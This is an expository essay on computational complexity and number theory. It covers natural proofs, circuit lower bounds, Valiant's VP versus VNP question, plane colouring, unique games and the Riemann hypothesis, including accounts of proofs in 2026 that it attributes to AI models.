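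Even if the older hypothesis is true, it does not guarantee that pseudorandom generators exist, because it concerns the hardest formulas, while a generator must be hard to break for typical seeds. The main evidence for the barrier's assumption is still that the best algorithms found in decades of work on factoring and discrete logarithms take roughly 2<sup>n^(1/3)</sup> steps. But the refutation shows that widely used assumptions about hardness can fail, so a conditional barrier is less secure than one like relativization, which depends on no unproved assumption.

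### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

Razborov and Rudich thought pessimism would be justified only if a long time passed without a lower bound proof that avoids their barrier. A proof can avoid the barrier by using a feature of the hard function that random functions lack, as diagonalization does.

In 2011, Williams proved that some problems in NEXP are too hard for ACC⁰ circuits. These circuits have constant depth and polynomial size, and they can use gates that test divisibility by any fixed number, including 6, which Smolensky's method could not handle.

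*Algorithms versus Circuit Lower Bounds* (Oliveira, 2018) describes the general theorem behind this result. Suppose an algorithm can decide whether a circuit of some type ever outputs 1, and is slightly faster than trying all 2<sup>n</sup> inputs. A speedup of n<sup>k</sup>, for a certain fixed k, is enough. Then, for most types of circuit, NEXP contains problems that polynomial-size circuits of that type cannot solve.

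In outline, the argument assumes that every problem in NEXP has small circuits of the given type. For a problem in NEXP whose solutions are about 2<sup>n</sup> bits long, this implies that whenever the answer is yes, some solution has a small circuit that outputs its i-th bit when given i. A computer can then guess this circuit instead of the whole solution.

The computer still has to check about 2<sup>n</sup> conditions on the solution. It uses the guessed circuit to build a second circuit, which takes the number of a condition and outputs 1 if the solution violates that condition. The solution is correct exactly when the second circuit never outputs 1. Trying every condition takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, but the faster algorithm can determine whether the circuit ever outputs 1 in fewer. The computer would therefore solve the problem faster than a hierarchy theorem for guessing machines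 allows, which is a contradiction.

Williams completed the proof by finding a fast enough algorithm for ACC⁰ circuits. Aaronson suggests that the proof could count as the first successful use of the polynomial method against circuits with gates for numbers such as 6, although it also relies on other techniques. Smolensky's proof does not work for these circuits, but Williams's algorithm uses its idea of replacing a circuit with a polynomial.

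Williams later showed that a proof of this kind cannot avoid constructivity. For typical circuit classes, NEXP contains problems too hard for the class exactly when there is a constructive property useful against it. If the class contains strong pseudorandom functions, the proof must avoid largeness. It is unclear whether ACC⁰ contains such functions, since no widely believed conjecture implies that it does. Williams's proof shows how a lower bound can avoid the natural proofs barrier, but Oliveira notes that a natural proof against ACC⁰ may still exist, so the barrier may not apply to this class.

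The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis led to a new lower bound in the same way. The class E<sup>NP</sup> contains the problems that a computer can solve in 2<sup>O(n)</sup> steps with an oracle for NP. OpenAI used its algorithm to show that some problem in E<sup>NP</sup> needs circuits with at least a constant times m√log m gates for infinitely many input lengths m. This bound applies to ordinary circuits of any depth.

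The factor √log m comes from the speed of the algorithm. Checking a guessed circuit with s gates means solving a formula with roughly s variables, which takes about 2<sup>s/√log s</sup> steps. This is fast enough to contradict the hierarchy theorem even if s is a small multiple of m√log m. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extended the result to stronger gates, such as AND and OR with any number of inputs, with a slightly smaller bound. These bounds are only just above linear, and E<sup>NP</sup> is thought to be much larger than NP. But they hold for general circuits, and they came from showing that 3-SAT is easier than expected.

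### Natural arguments inside larger proofs

The barrier also allows natural arguments in part of a proof. *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone might give a natural proof of a statement A, then derive a strong lower bound B from A with a different kind of argument. The barrier rules out a natural proof of B, but not this combination.

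Eric Allender and Michal Koucký had found a possible example in 2010. They showed that, for certain problems, a lower bound of n<sup>1+ε</sup> for constant-depth circuits with majority gates would imply a superpolynomial one, because one can solve a large instance of such a problem by solving many smaller instances of it. If polynomial-size circuits existed, using them only on small instances would give circuits of nearly linear size for the large ones. A random function can't be broken up in this way, so this step is not natural. Aaronson thinks it is not totally implausible that a natural proof could supply the n<sup>1+ε</sup> bound.

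Nobody has yet completed such a proof. Many known methods prove weak lower bounds of about the required strength, but for other problems or other types of circuit. *Efficient adversaries* describes a further obstacle, the locality barrier, which explains why turning weak lower bounds into strong ones will require substantial new ideas.

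## VP versus VNP: a warm-up problem solved in November 2026

While progress on lower bounds for Boolean circuits stalled, other theorists studied circuits that add and multiply numbers. In 1979 Leslie Valiant posed a version of P versus NP for these algebraic circuits, and complexity theorists came to regard it as a warm-up for the original problem. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that settles Valiant's question.

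### The determinant and the permanent

The permanent and the determinant are both calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. Both use every product that can be made by multiplying one entry from each row, with no two entries from the same column. The permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted instead of added. For a matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

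In the matching problem, we can use a determinant to test whether every worker can have a different job. If a matrix has a 1 wherever a worker can do a job and a 0 elsewhere, its permanent counts the ways of assigning the jobs. Valiant proved that computing such permanents is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

An n × n matrix has n! products, but row subtraction, the shortcut from the matching problem, gives the determinant without adding them all up. In the example, subtracting twice the first row from the second leaves the rows 2, 3 and 0, −1. Only one product is now nonzero, and it gives the determinant, −2. But the subtraction has changed the permanent from 22 to −2, so the shortcut doesn't work for the permanent.

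The best methods for the permanent are much slower. Ryser's formula has one term for each set of columns, which in the 2 × 2 case gives

ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) estimates that this formula takes about 970 billion operations for a 30 × 30 matrix, while the determinant takes 810,000.

### Valiant's two classes

An algebraic circuit combines variables and constants using addition and multiplication gates. For example, three gates can compute (a + b)(c + d). VP is the class of families of polynomials whose algebraic circuit size, number of variables, and degree all grow at most polynomially. The determinant is in VP. Computing it by row reduction requires division, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points to an algorithm by Stuart Berkowitz that uses only addition and multiplication.

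A polynomial family f is in VNP if there is a family g in VP such that

f(x) = Σ g(x, e),

where the sum runs over all strings e of m bits, and m is polynomial in n. Ryser's formula shows that the permanent is in VNP. In the 2 × 2 case, let e₁ and e₂ record which columns are in the set, and let

g = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)(ae₁ + be₂)(ce₁ + de₂).

The strings 11, 10, 01 and 00 give (a + b)(c + d), −ac, −bd and 0, which add up to the permanent. For larger matrices, g still has a small circuit, but the sum has 2<sup>n</sup> terms.

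Valiant also proved that the permanent is complete for VNP, so any polynomial in VNP can be written as the permanent of a matrix that is not much larger. According to *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025), the proof depends on turning a sum of many permanents into a single permanent. This step fails for the determinant, and if it worked, VP and VNP would be equal.

Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ, which means that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits. The one exception is in number systems of characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Plus and minus are the same there, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. Any correct proof that the permanent is hard must therefore fail in characteristic 2.

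### Why theorists expected it to be easier

Valiant's question differs from P versus NP in two ways that should both make a lower bound easier to prove. The solver can only add and multiply, and the task is closer to counting solutions than to finding one. Counting is at least as hard, since a count shows whether there are any solutions.

An algebraic circuit must also produce the right polynomial, not just the right values on bits. The polynomials x² and x agree at 0 and 1, so a Boolean circuit can use either, but an algebraic circuit that computes one does not compute the other. Theorists can also use algebra to study a polynomial's degree and coefficients.

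These advantages led to slightly stronger lower bounds. Nobody had proved more than a linear lower bound for general Boolean circuits computing a function in NP, but for algebraic circuits Volker Strassen and Walter Baur had proved a bound proportional to t log t, where t is the number of variables. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026), this was still the best bound in November 2026 for an explicit polynomial of moderate degree.

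Nobody could show that solving Valiant's question would settle P versus NP, so it was not a leading special case in Polya's sense. The known implication goes the other way. If NP needs Boolean circuits of more than polynomial size, then VP and VNP differ, although for some number systems this depends on a further conjecture. So anyone who proved P ≠ NP through circuits would expect to prove Valiant's conjecture too, which was a good reason to try that conjecture first.

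### Reducing the problem to shallow circuits

As with Boolean circuits, theorists began by limiting the depth, but here they could reduce the general problem to the limited one. In 2008 Manindra Agrawal and V. Vinay showed that strong enough lower bounds at depth four would imply lower bounds for all algebraic circuits, and later papers sharpened the result.

A depth-four formula is a sum of products of sums of products. To convert a general circuit for a polynomial of degree d into this form, we cut the computation into pieces of degree about √d. The polynomial becomes a sum of products of roughly √d such pieces, and we can write each piece as a sum of monomials. Forbes, Shpilka and Volk (2017) state in *Succinct Hitting Sets and Barriers to Proving Algebraic Circuits Lower Bounds* that this turns a circuit of size s into a formula of size s<sup>O(√d)</sup>.

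If we ignore constants, every polynomial of degree 100 with a circuit of size n³ has a depth-four formula of size n³⁰. Proving that a polynomial of degree 100 needs a larger depth-four formula would therefore show that it has no circuit of size n³. To rule out circuits of every polynomial size, the exponent in the depth-four lower bound has to grow faster than √d, where d is the degree.

By 2014 several groups had proved lower bounds of (nd)<sup>Ω(√d)</sup> for explicit polynomials, under the condition that every gate computes a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree. The conversion satisfies this condition, so a bound whose exponent grew faster than √d would have proved VP ≠ VNP.

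No one achieved the improvement, because all the known methods gave similar bounds for some polynomials that have small general circuits. The conversion gives those polynomials formulas of size s<sup>O(√d)</sup>, so a larger lower bound for them would be false. Razborov's method for circuits without NOT gates had the same flaw, since it also made the easy matching problem look hard. The algebraic reduction was sound, but the methods for proving lower bounds could not reach the threshold it required.

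### Rank, and the 2021 bound for every constant depth

Most of these methods measure the rank of a matrix built from a polynomial's coefficients. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. For a polynomial in x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, the matrix can have a row for each x and a column for each y. The product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + 3y₂) gives the rows 1, 3 and 1, 3, which have rank 1. The polynomial x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ gives the rows 1, 0 and 0, 1, which have rank 2.

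The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so writing x₁y₁ + … + x₁₀₀y₁₀₀ as a sum of products like the first example requires at least 100 products. Proofs for stronger circuits use larger matrices, but they still show that small circuits produce low rank and that the chosen polynomial has high rank.

In 2021 Nutan Limaye, Srikanth Srinivasan and Sébastien Tavenas used this approach to prove superpolynomial lower bounds for algebraic circuits of every constant depth. They divided the variables into groups and converted the circuit so that each term uses one variable from each group. They then measured the rank relative to the largest possible rank. Their proof did not cover all fields, and Forbes extended it to finite fields in 2024.

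This relaxed the restriction on depth further than any earlier result, but the bound weakens as the depth grows. It also applies to the product of a long list of matrices, which general circuits compute easily. In October 2026, Garlík and colleagues showed that the whole argument can be carried out in a fairly weak system of logic, whose reasoning is roughly as powerful as computing determinants. They suggested that a lower bound for general circuits would need stronger reasoning than these rank arguments use.

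### Was there a natural proofs barrier?

Rank arguments closely resemble natural proofs. To check that a matrix has high rank, one computes a determinant, which is easy. If that determinant is nonzero for one polynomial, it is nonzero for almost all of them, so the property is also large.

But it was unclear whether this was a real obstacle. The Boolean barrier depends on small circuits that produce functions no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Algebraic circuits might be too weak to do the same with polynomials. Forbes and colleagues showed that the algebraic barrier exists if and only if there is a suitable "succinct hitting set". This is a collection of polynomials with small circuits such that every efficient algebraic test, unless it is zero everywhere, is nonzero on at least one of them. If such a set exists, no efficient test can be zero on all the easy polynomials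 and nonzero on a hard one.

Forbes and colleagues constructed succinct hitting sets against several restricted kinds of test, which was the first evidence for the barrier. *On the Existence of Algebraic Natural Proofs* (Chatterjee, Kumar and Ramya, 2020) brought together later results for and against it. Efficient tests exist for both VP and VNP if the coefficients are small whole numbers. But *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (2020) proved that there is no efficient test for all of VNP if the permanent is hard enough. Even a proof of the barrier would have been progress, because *Lower Bounds from Succinct Hitting Sets* (Chatterjee and Tengse, 2023) showed that such a proof would imply VP ≠ VNP or have another strong consequence.

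Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had proposed a different approach, Geometric Complexity Theory. The question is how large a matrix must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an n × n matrix. For n = 2, changing b to −b is enough, because it turns the determinant ad − bc into the permanent ad + bc. For n = 3, changing the signs of entries cannot work. The three products with a plus sign in the determinant use each of the nine entries once, and so do the three with a minus sign. The signs given to the entries would have to multiply to +1 in each of the first three products and −1 in each of the other three, so the product of all nine signs would have to be both +1 and −1.

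A larger matrix does work, and Mulmuley and Sohoni hoped to prove that the matrix must be very large. Their program uses algebraic geometry and the theory of symmetry. The determinant has many symmetries that the permanent lacks. For example, subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged but can change the permanent.

### The two proofs

Anthropic released its proof first. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper that an internal Claude model wrote, together with a Lean proof of about 73,000 lines. OpenAI released its paper, also with a Lean proof, about four hours later.

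Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs algebraic circuits of size 2<sup>Ω((log n)^(4/3))</sup>, and OpenAI proved a bound of 2<sup>Ω((log n)^(5/4))</sup>. If we ignore the constants, these are n<sup>(log n)^(1/3)</sup> and n<sup>(log n)^(1/4)</sup>. Both exponents grow without limit, so the bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but the exponents grow slowly. When log n is a million, they are about 100 and 32. The best known circuits have size about 2<sup>n</sup>.

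*Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) credits a later OpenAI paper with a bound of exp(Ω((log n)²/(log log n)²)), which gives roughly n<sup>2,500</sup> for the same n. The bound also holds in characteristic 2 for a different polynomial, which sums the products along all Hamiltonian cycles in a network.

None of these bounds shows that the permanent needs exponential-size circuits. The proof that VNP has no efficient test assumes such hardness, so whether an algebraic natural proofs barrier exists remains open.

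Both proofs draw on older work, though not mainly on the shallow circuit bounds. Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a theory that grew out of matrix multiplication. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks reduces the count from 64 to 49 for 4 × 4 matrices and from 512 to 343 for 8 × 8 matrices. The number of multiplications needed for large matrices therefore depends on what happens when a small problem is repeatedly combined with itself.

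Strassen later found a general duality theorem about such long-run efficiency. *Asymptotic Spectra* (Wigderson and Zuiddam, 2025) describes it as a vast generalization of linear programming duality. In a standard linear programming example, either some combination of foods supplies all the required nutrients within a budget, or one can put prices on the nutrients that prove no combination does. In Strassen's theory, either one object can be converted into another efficiently in the long run, or some numerical measure proves that it can't.

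An either-or theorem like this suits a proof by cases. Anthropic's proof handles one case with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a similar first impression of both papers, describing a difficult "compression" or "shortening" step followed by diagonalization. The compression may serve the same purpose as the faster algorithm in Williams's proof about ACC⁰ circuits.

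The rank argument is the clearest link to the work on shallow circuits. Rank alone was not enough to extend that work to general circuits, and the new proof uses it in only one of its cases. Neither Fortnow nor Aaronson mentions depth reduction, the depth-four bounds or the 2021 theorem as an ingredient. By their accounts, the proofs bypassed Geometric Complexity Theory, although they answer its original question. Any matrix whose determinant equals the permanent must be at least as large as Anthropic's bound, up to the constant in the exponent.

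Aaronson thinks the proofs avoid the natural proofs barrier by using diagonalization. He expects there is also an explanation for how they avoid an algebraic form of relativization, but he doesn't know it yet.

The lower bound for general algebraic circuits rose from t log t to superpolynomial with no intermediate improvements. The decisive ideas came from matrix multiplication and from diagonalization, which is older than the P versus NP question. Theorists had expected to reach such a bound by strengthening the bounds for shallow circuits.

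### Is P versus NP next?

Two days after the proofs appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that for the first time he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". The day before, Fortnow had written that the problem remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

Aaronson's main reason is the speed at which AI systems are proving lower bounds. By then OpenAI had also proved a lower bound for matrix multiplication, which he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. He is less impressed by VP ≠ VNP as evidence that P ≠ NP is true. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP raised it only to 96%.

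Fortnow considers VP ≠ VNP a major step, but objects that it provides no technique for dealing with the full power of computation. One reason is that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. It is easy to test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. A nonzero polynomial of degree 100 is zero at no more than 1% of points if we choose each variable at random from 10,000 numbers, so a few random trials are enough. By contrast, a Boolean formula with 100 variables can be true for just one of 2<sup>100</sup> assignments, which random trials would almost certainly miss. Deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true is NP-complete, even if the formula is just an AND of ORs.

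Depth is another difference. Every circuit in VP can be converted into one of polynomial size and depth O((log n)²), but nobody knows how to do this for every polynomial-size Boolean circuit. The closest Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is therefore the statement that Boolean circuits of polynomial size and this depth cannot count the solutions to NP problems. Fortnow points out that this is weaker than the statement that NP needs circuits of more than polynomial size, and that VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even the weaker statement.

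Other theorists also distinguish the achievement from its consequences for P versus NP. According to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, Tom Gur of Cambridge said that the advance went far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, but that its range of application needs more study. Varun Kanade of Oxford said P versus NP would still require new mathematical methods.

Fortnow returned to the question on 3 December. He wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no neural network of feasible size can solve the clique problem, whatever its weights. A reader named Patrick replied on Computational Complexity that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres must once have looked just as hopeless, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. He added that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months.

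Fortnow has the better argument about this result, because nobody has shown how to extend it to Boolean circuits. But the lack of a known technique is weak evidence about how long it will take to find one. In June 2026, he wrote on Computational Complexity (2026) that approaches through circuit complexity, proof complexity and algebraic geometry had stalled far below the full power of polynomial time. Less than six months later, a proof of VP ≠ VNP appeared that used essentially no algebraic geometry.

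## Three problems settled in late 2026: plane colouring, unique games and the Riemann hypothesis

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP made little use of the lower bounds that theorists had proved for shallow circuits. Three other famous problems were settled in the same autumn. The solutions to plane colouring and the Riemann hypothesis each went through an easier problem that mathematicians had studied decades earlier, but it is much less clear that the solution to unique games did.

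OpenAI released solutions to 377 open questions on 6 October 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the model had failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. The release included the results on plane colouring and unique games, and a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. A full proof of the hypothesis followed on 20 November.

### Colouring the plane

The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour.

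Three colours are not enough. Two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1 and a side in common form a rhombus whose far corners are √3 apart. The ends of the shared side have different colours, so with only three colours, both far corners must have the third. A copy of the rhombus can be rotated about one far corner until its other far corner is one unit from the original's. Those two corners both have the colour of the fixed corner, which breaks the rule.

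Seven colours are enough. One can tile the plane with regular hexagons with sides of 0.45. Each hexagon is 0.9 across at its widest, so no two points in it are one unit apart. The seven colours can be arranged so that different hexagons of the same colour are always more than one unit apart.

Nobody improved on these bounds for nearly 70 years, as Gasarch (2026) recounts in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey found a set of 1,581 points that needs five colours, and Jaan Parts later reduced it to 509.

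The special case concerns measurable colourings, in which the points of each colour form a set with a well-defined area. Any set you could draw has an area, but the axiom of choice implies that some sets have none. In 1981 Kenneth Falconer proved that a measurable colouring needs at least five colours (Soifer 2009, *Measurable Chromatic Number of the Plane*). Measurability makes a lower bound easier to prove because there are fewer colourings to rule out.

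Here is how it helps, with some technical steps left out. Suppose a measurable colouring uses only red, blue, green and yellow. Some point P lies on a border between two colours, say red and blue, with a substantial amount of both very close to it. Almost every point one unit from P must then be green or yellow. If such a point were in a mostly red area, for example, we could shift it and P slightly to get two red points one unit apart.

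When a rhombus has a far corner at P, one end of its shared side is green and the other is yellow, so the opposite corner is red or blue. Turning the rhombus around P shows that almost all of the circle of radius √3 centred at P is red or blue.

Points of this circle that are one unit apart have different colours, so a rotation that moves every point a distance of one unit swaps red and blue, and doing it twice restores the colours. Red therefore covers half of the circle. But the angle of the rotation has cosine 5/6, so it is not a rational fraction of a full turn, and repeating the double rotation brings any point arbitrarily close to every other point. A measurable set that such a rotation leaves unchanged must cover almost all of the circle or almost none of it, so red cannot cover half.

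If the colouring need not be measurable, two colours are enough for this circle. The steps divide it into infinitely many endless chains, and one can choose a starting point on each chain and alternate the colours from there. The red points then form a set with no well-defined length. The number of colours needed can therefore depend on whether the colouring must be measurable, so Falconer's result left open for 37 years whether four colours might be enough for the plane. De Grey settled that question using a finite set of points, for which measurability makes no difference.

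OpenAI proved that the plane needs at least six colours, and the result has a Lean proof. Gasarch had assumed that the model found a larger graph by a clever search, but the argument has two quite different steps:

1. If the plane has a proper 5-colouring, it also has a weakly measurable one.
2. No weakly measurable proper 5-colouring exists.

The first step reduces the general problem to a special case, as Frey and Ribet did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Gasarch doesn't define "weakly measurable", but he says that using such colourings to prove something about all colourings is new. The example of the circle shows why this step needs a proof. The circle has 2-colourings but no measurable ones, so its 2-colourings can't be converted into measurable ones.

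The second step is also new, because Falconer had ruled out only four colours. With a fifth colour, the points one unit from P could have any of three colours, so the opposite corner of the rhombus would no longer have to be red or blue. Falconer's special case was therefore a stepping stone because the general problem could be reduced to it, although his bound was too weak to finish the proof. The reduction came 45 years after his theorem, whereas Wiles already had his reduction when he started.

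The plane is now known to need either six or seven colours. A reader's comment on Aaronson's *Amazing progress on longstanding open problems* explains that if five colours are not enough for the plane, they are not enough for some finite set of points either. A larger version of de Grey's graph must therefore exist, and a search could in principle have found it.

### Unique games

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture is about satisfying as many constraints as possible when each involves two variables. For example, let x, y and z take values from 0 to 6, with arithmetic modulo 7, and consider

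y = x + 2, z = y + 3, x = z + 1.

These constraints are unique because each value of one variable leaves exactly one value for the other. Combining all three gives x = x + 6, which is impossible, so no values satisfy them all, but x = 0, y = 2 and z = 5 satisfy the first two.

One can easily test whether every constraint in a list can be satisfied, by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. This method breaks down if even the best solution violates a few constraints. If it violates 1% of them at random, a chain of 200 constraints has only about a 13% chance of containing no violations.

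The conjecture is that, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish lists in which one can satisfy 99% of the constraints from lists in which one can satisfy at most 1%. The same is conjectured for percentages even closer to 100 and 0. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that theorists cared because the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than a standard method called semidefinite programming.

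The best-known restricted result concerns 2-to-2 constraints, in which each value of one variable leaves two values for the other. For example, a constraint on x and y could require both to be in {0, 1}, both in {2, 3} or both in {4, 5}. In 2018 several groups together completed a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists of 2-to-2 constraints where almost all can be satisfied together from lists where almost none can. Bafna, Chou and Song (2018), in *An Exposition of Dinur-Khot-Kindler-Minzer-Safra’s Proof*, called this a major step towards the Unique Games Conjecture and the strongest evidence for it.

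The theorem gives half of the conjecture in a fairly literal sense. We can replace "x and y are in the same pair" with two unique constraints, "y equals x" and "y is the other member of x's pair". Any values that satisfy the original constraint satisfy exactly one of the new ones. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish lists of unique constraints where nearly half can be satisfied together from lists where almost none can. The conjecture requires nearly all instead of nearly half, which this replacement cannot achieve because the two new constraints always contradict each other.

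The half result also answered one reason for doubting that unique games are NP-hard, which was that they have subexponential algorithms. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) points out that the half-satisfiable version already had such an algorithm too, so the theorem showed that a problem can have one and still be NP-hard.

OpenAI's release contains a proof of the full conjecture. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists it among the proofs with a Lean version. Experts' reports on the method mostly concern how it encodes the values of variables. Hardness proofs of this kind encode each value as a string of bits, so that a test can check a constraint by reading only a few of them. One such encoding, the long code, lists the output of every yes-or-no function on the value. For a value of 10 bits, that takes 2<sup>1,024</sup> bits. The short code keeps only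 functions given by low-degree polynomials, and takes 2<sup>56</sup> bits for the same value if the degree is at most two. The 2018 proof depended on understanding a graph closely related to this degree-two code.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told Aaronson on the night of the release that the new proof uses neither the long code nor the short code. She said it uses "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, and that she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help. The new proof therefore seems to replace the central device of the 2018 proof. But neither she nor Fortnow says whether it uses the 2-to-2 theorem in another way, such as a starting point, so it is unclear whether that theorem helped lead to the new proof.

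Moshkovitz also noticed that OpenAI's paper proves the main consequences of the unique games conjecture directly. Theorists had hoped to derive these results from the conjecture, but they can be proved without it.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its finite-field analogue

For numbers s with real part greater than 1, the Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

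and there is a natural way to extend it to other complex numbers. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½, which means that they lie on a single vertical line.

The zeros determine how regularly the primes are distributed. The easiest version of the hypothesis to understand, given in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), compares the number of primes up to n with the number we would expect if each integer x were prime with probability 1/ln x. Under the hypothesis, the difference is never much larger than √n. For n = 10<sup>12</sup>, the difference is about 38,000, while √n is a million. A zero with real part σ would produce differences of about n<sup>σ</sup>. At n = 10<sup>24</sup>, that means 10<sup>12</sup> if σ is ½ and 10<sup>21</sup> if σ is 7/8.

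The Riemann hypothesis has an analogue for curves over finite fields, such as the integers modulo a prime q. For an elliptic curve, let a be q minus the number of solutions. This is the same quantity that a modular form matches if the curve is modular. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that a lies between −2√q and 2√q.

This is a statement about zeros, because the curve has its own zeta function, whose zeros come from the equation

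1 − aT + qT² = 0, where T = q<sup>−s</sup>.

Hasse's bound gives a² ≤ 4q, so the two roots are complex conjugates or equal. Their product is 1/q, so each has absolute value 1/√q. Since the absolute value of q<sup>−s</sup> is q<sup>−Re(s)</sup>, the real part of s is ½.

André Weil proved the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for all curves over finite fields in the 1940s, and Pierre Deligne extended it to higher dimensions in the 1970s. These theorems were good evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, but they are not special cases of it, because they don't cover Riemann's own zeta function. Weil's proof uses the surface formed by all pairs of points on the curve, and nobody knew a suitable counterpart of that surface for whole numbers.

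Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary proof for many curves in 1969. For the curve y² = f(x) over a field with q elements, he constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes to a high order m at every x for which f(x) is a square, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are also zero there. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m such values of x. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish to order 20 at no more than 50 points. The same argument limits the number of x for which f(x) is not a square. Because the two groups together make up the whole field, an upper bound on the size of one gives a lower bound on the size of the other.

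The obstacle to using this argument for whole numbers is multiplicity. A polynomial has derivatives, but 12 does not.

### Partial results on the original hypothesis

One line of work counts zeros on the critical line, where the real part is ½. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie there, and later mathematicians raised the proportion known to do so to 5/12. In August 2026, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, by Anthropic's model Claude, raised it to just over 67%.

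This was a large improvement, but Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof. A theorem about two thirds of the zeros does not limit how far the others can be from the line. Even a proportion of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, because infinitely many exceptions could still make up a vanishing fraction of all zeros.

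Another line of work tries to exclude zeros far from the line. In 1896 Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved that no zero has real part 1, which was enough to show that the number of primes up to n is approximately n/ln n. Later results excluded zeros from a region just to the left of 1, but that region is narrower at greater heights. In the simplest version, its width halves each time the number of digits in the height doubles. For more than a century nobody could exclude a strip of fixed width.

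OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that for some fixed ε greater than 0, no zero has real part greater than 1 − ε. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) gives ε = 1/8 for the first proof. The full hypothesis is the case ε = ½. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker one (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). The proof used techniques that he and Alexander Dunn had developed for another problem, and Dunn called it a synthesis of well-known ideas.

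Within weeks, mathematicians extended the strip result to other zeta functions. Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, proved a version for every number field, at first with ε = 1/6000. Cook reports that this rose to 1/32 and that a further paper reached 0.12511, still far from ½. On 23 October Dunn told Georgia Tech, for *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, that it was too early to say whether the method would help with the full hypothesis.

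### The proof of November 2026

Four weeks later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. He released the proof only as Lean code, in about 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof, after several independently written programs had checked the proof.

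Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's. He had been trying to combine two ideas from what he calls a toy setting, apparently the finite-field theorems of Weil and Deligne. He and Claude had a new and much simpler proof of those theorems using Fourier analysis, and it suggested what to look for over the whole numbers.

A chain of theta lifts replaces multiplicity. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a generalization of a modular form, into another that belongs to a different group of symmetries. Each lift acts as one more order of vanishing. Claude suggested that for a sum over the primes up to X, the chain should have length √X, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000 lifts.

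*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains where the chain is used. Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The proof studies the difference

G(x) = Σ Λ(n)(x/n − 1) − (x ln x − (1 + γ)x),

where the sum runs over n up to x, and γ is about 0.577. For x = 10, the sum is about 9.11 and the expected value in brackets about 7.25, so G is 1.86. The theta lifts, together with much other number theory, show that certain positive combinations of such differences are at most about x<sup>½+9ε</sup>, for any small ε. This holds throughout infinitely many long ranges, each running from some number Y to Y<sup>3/2</sup>, for example from 10,000 to a million.

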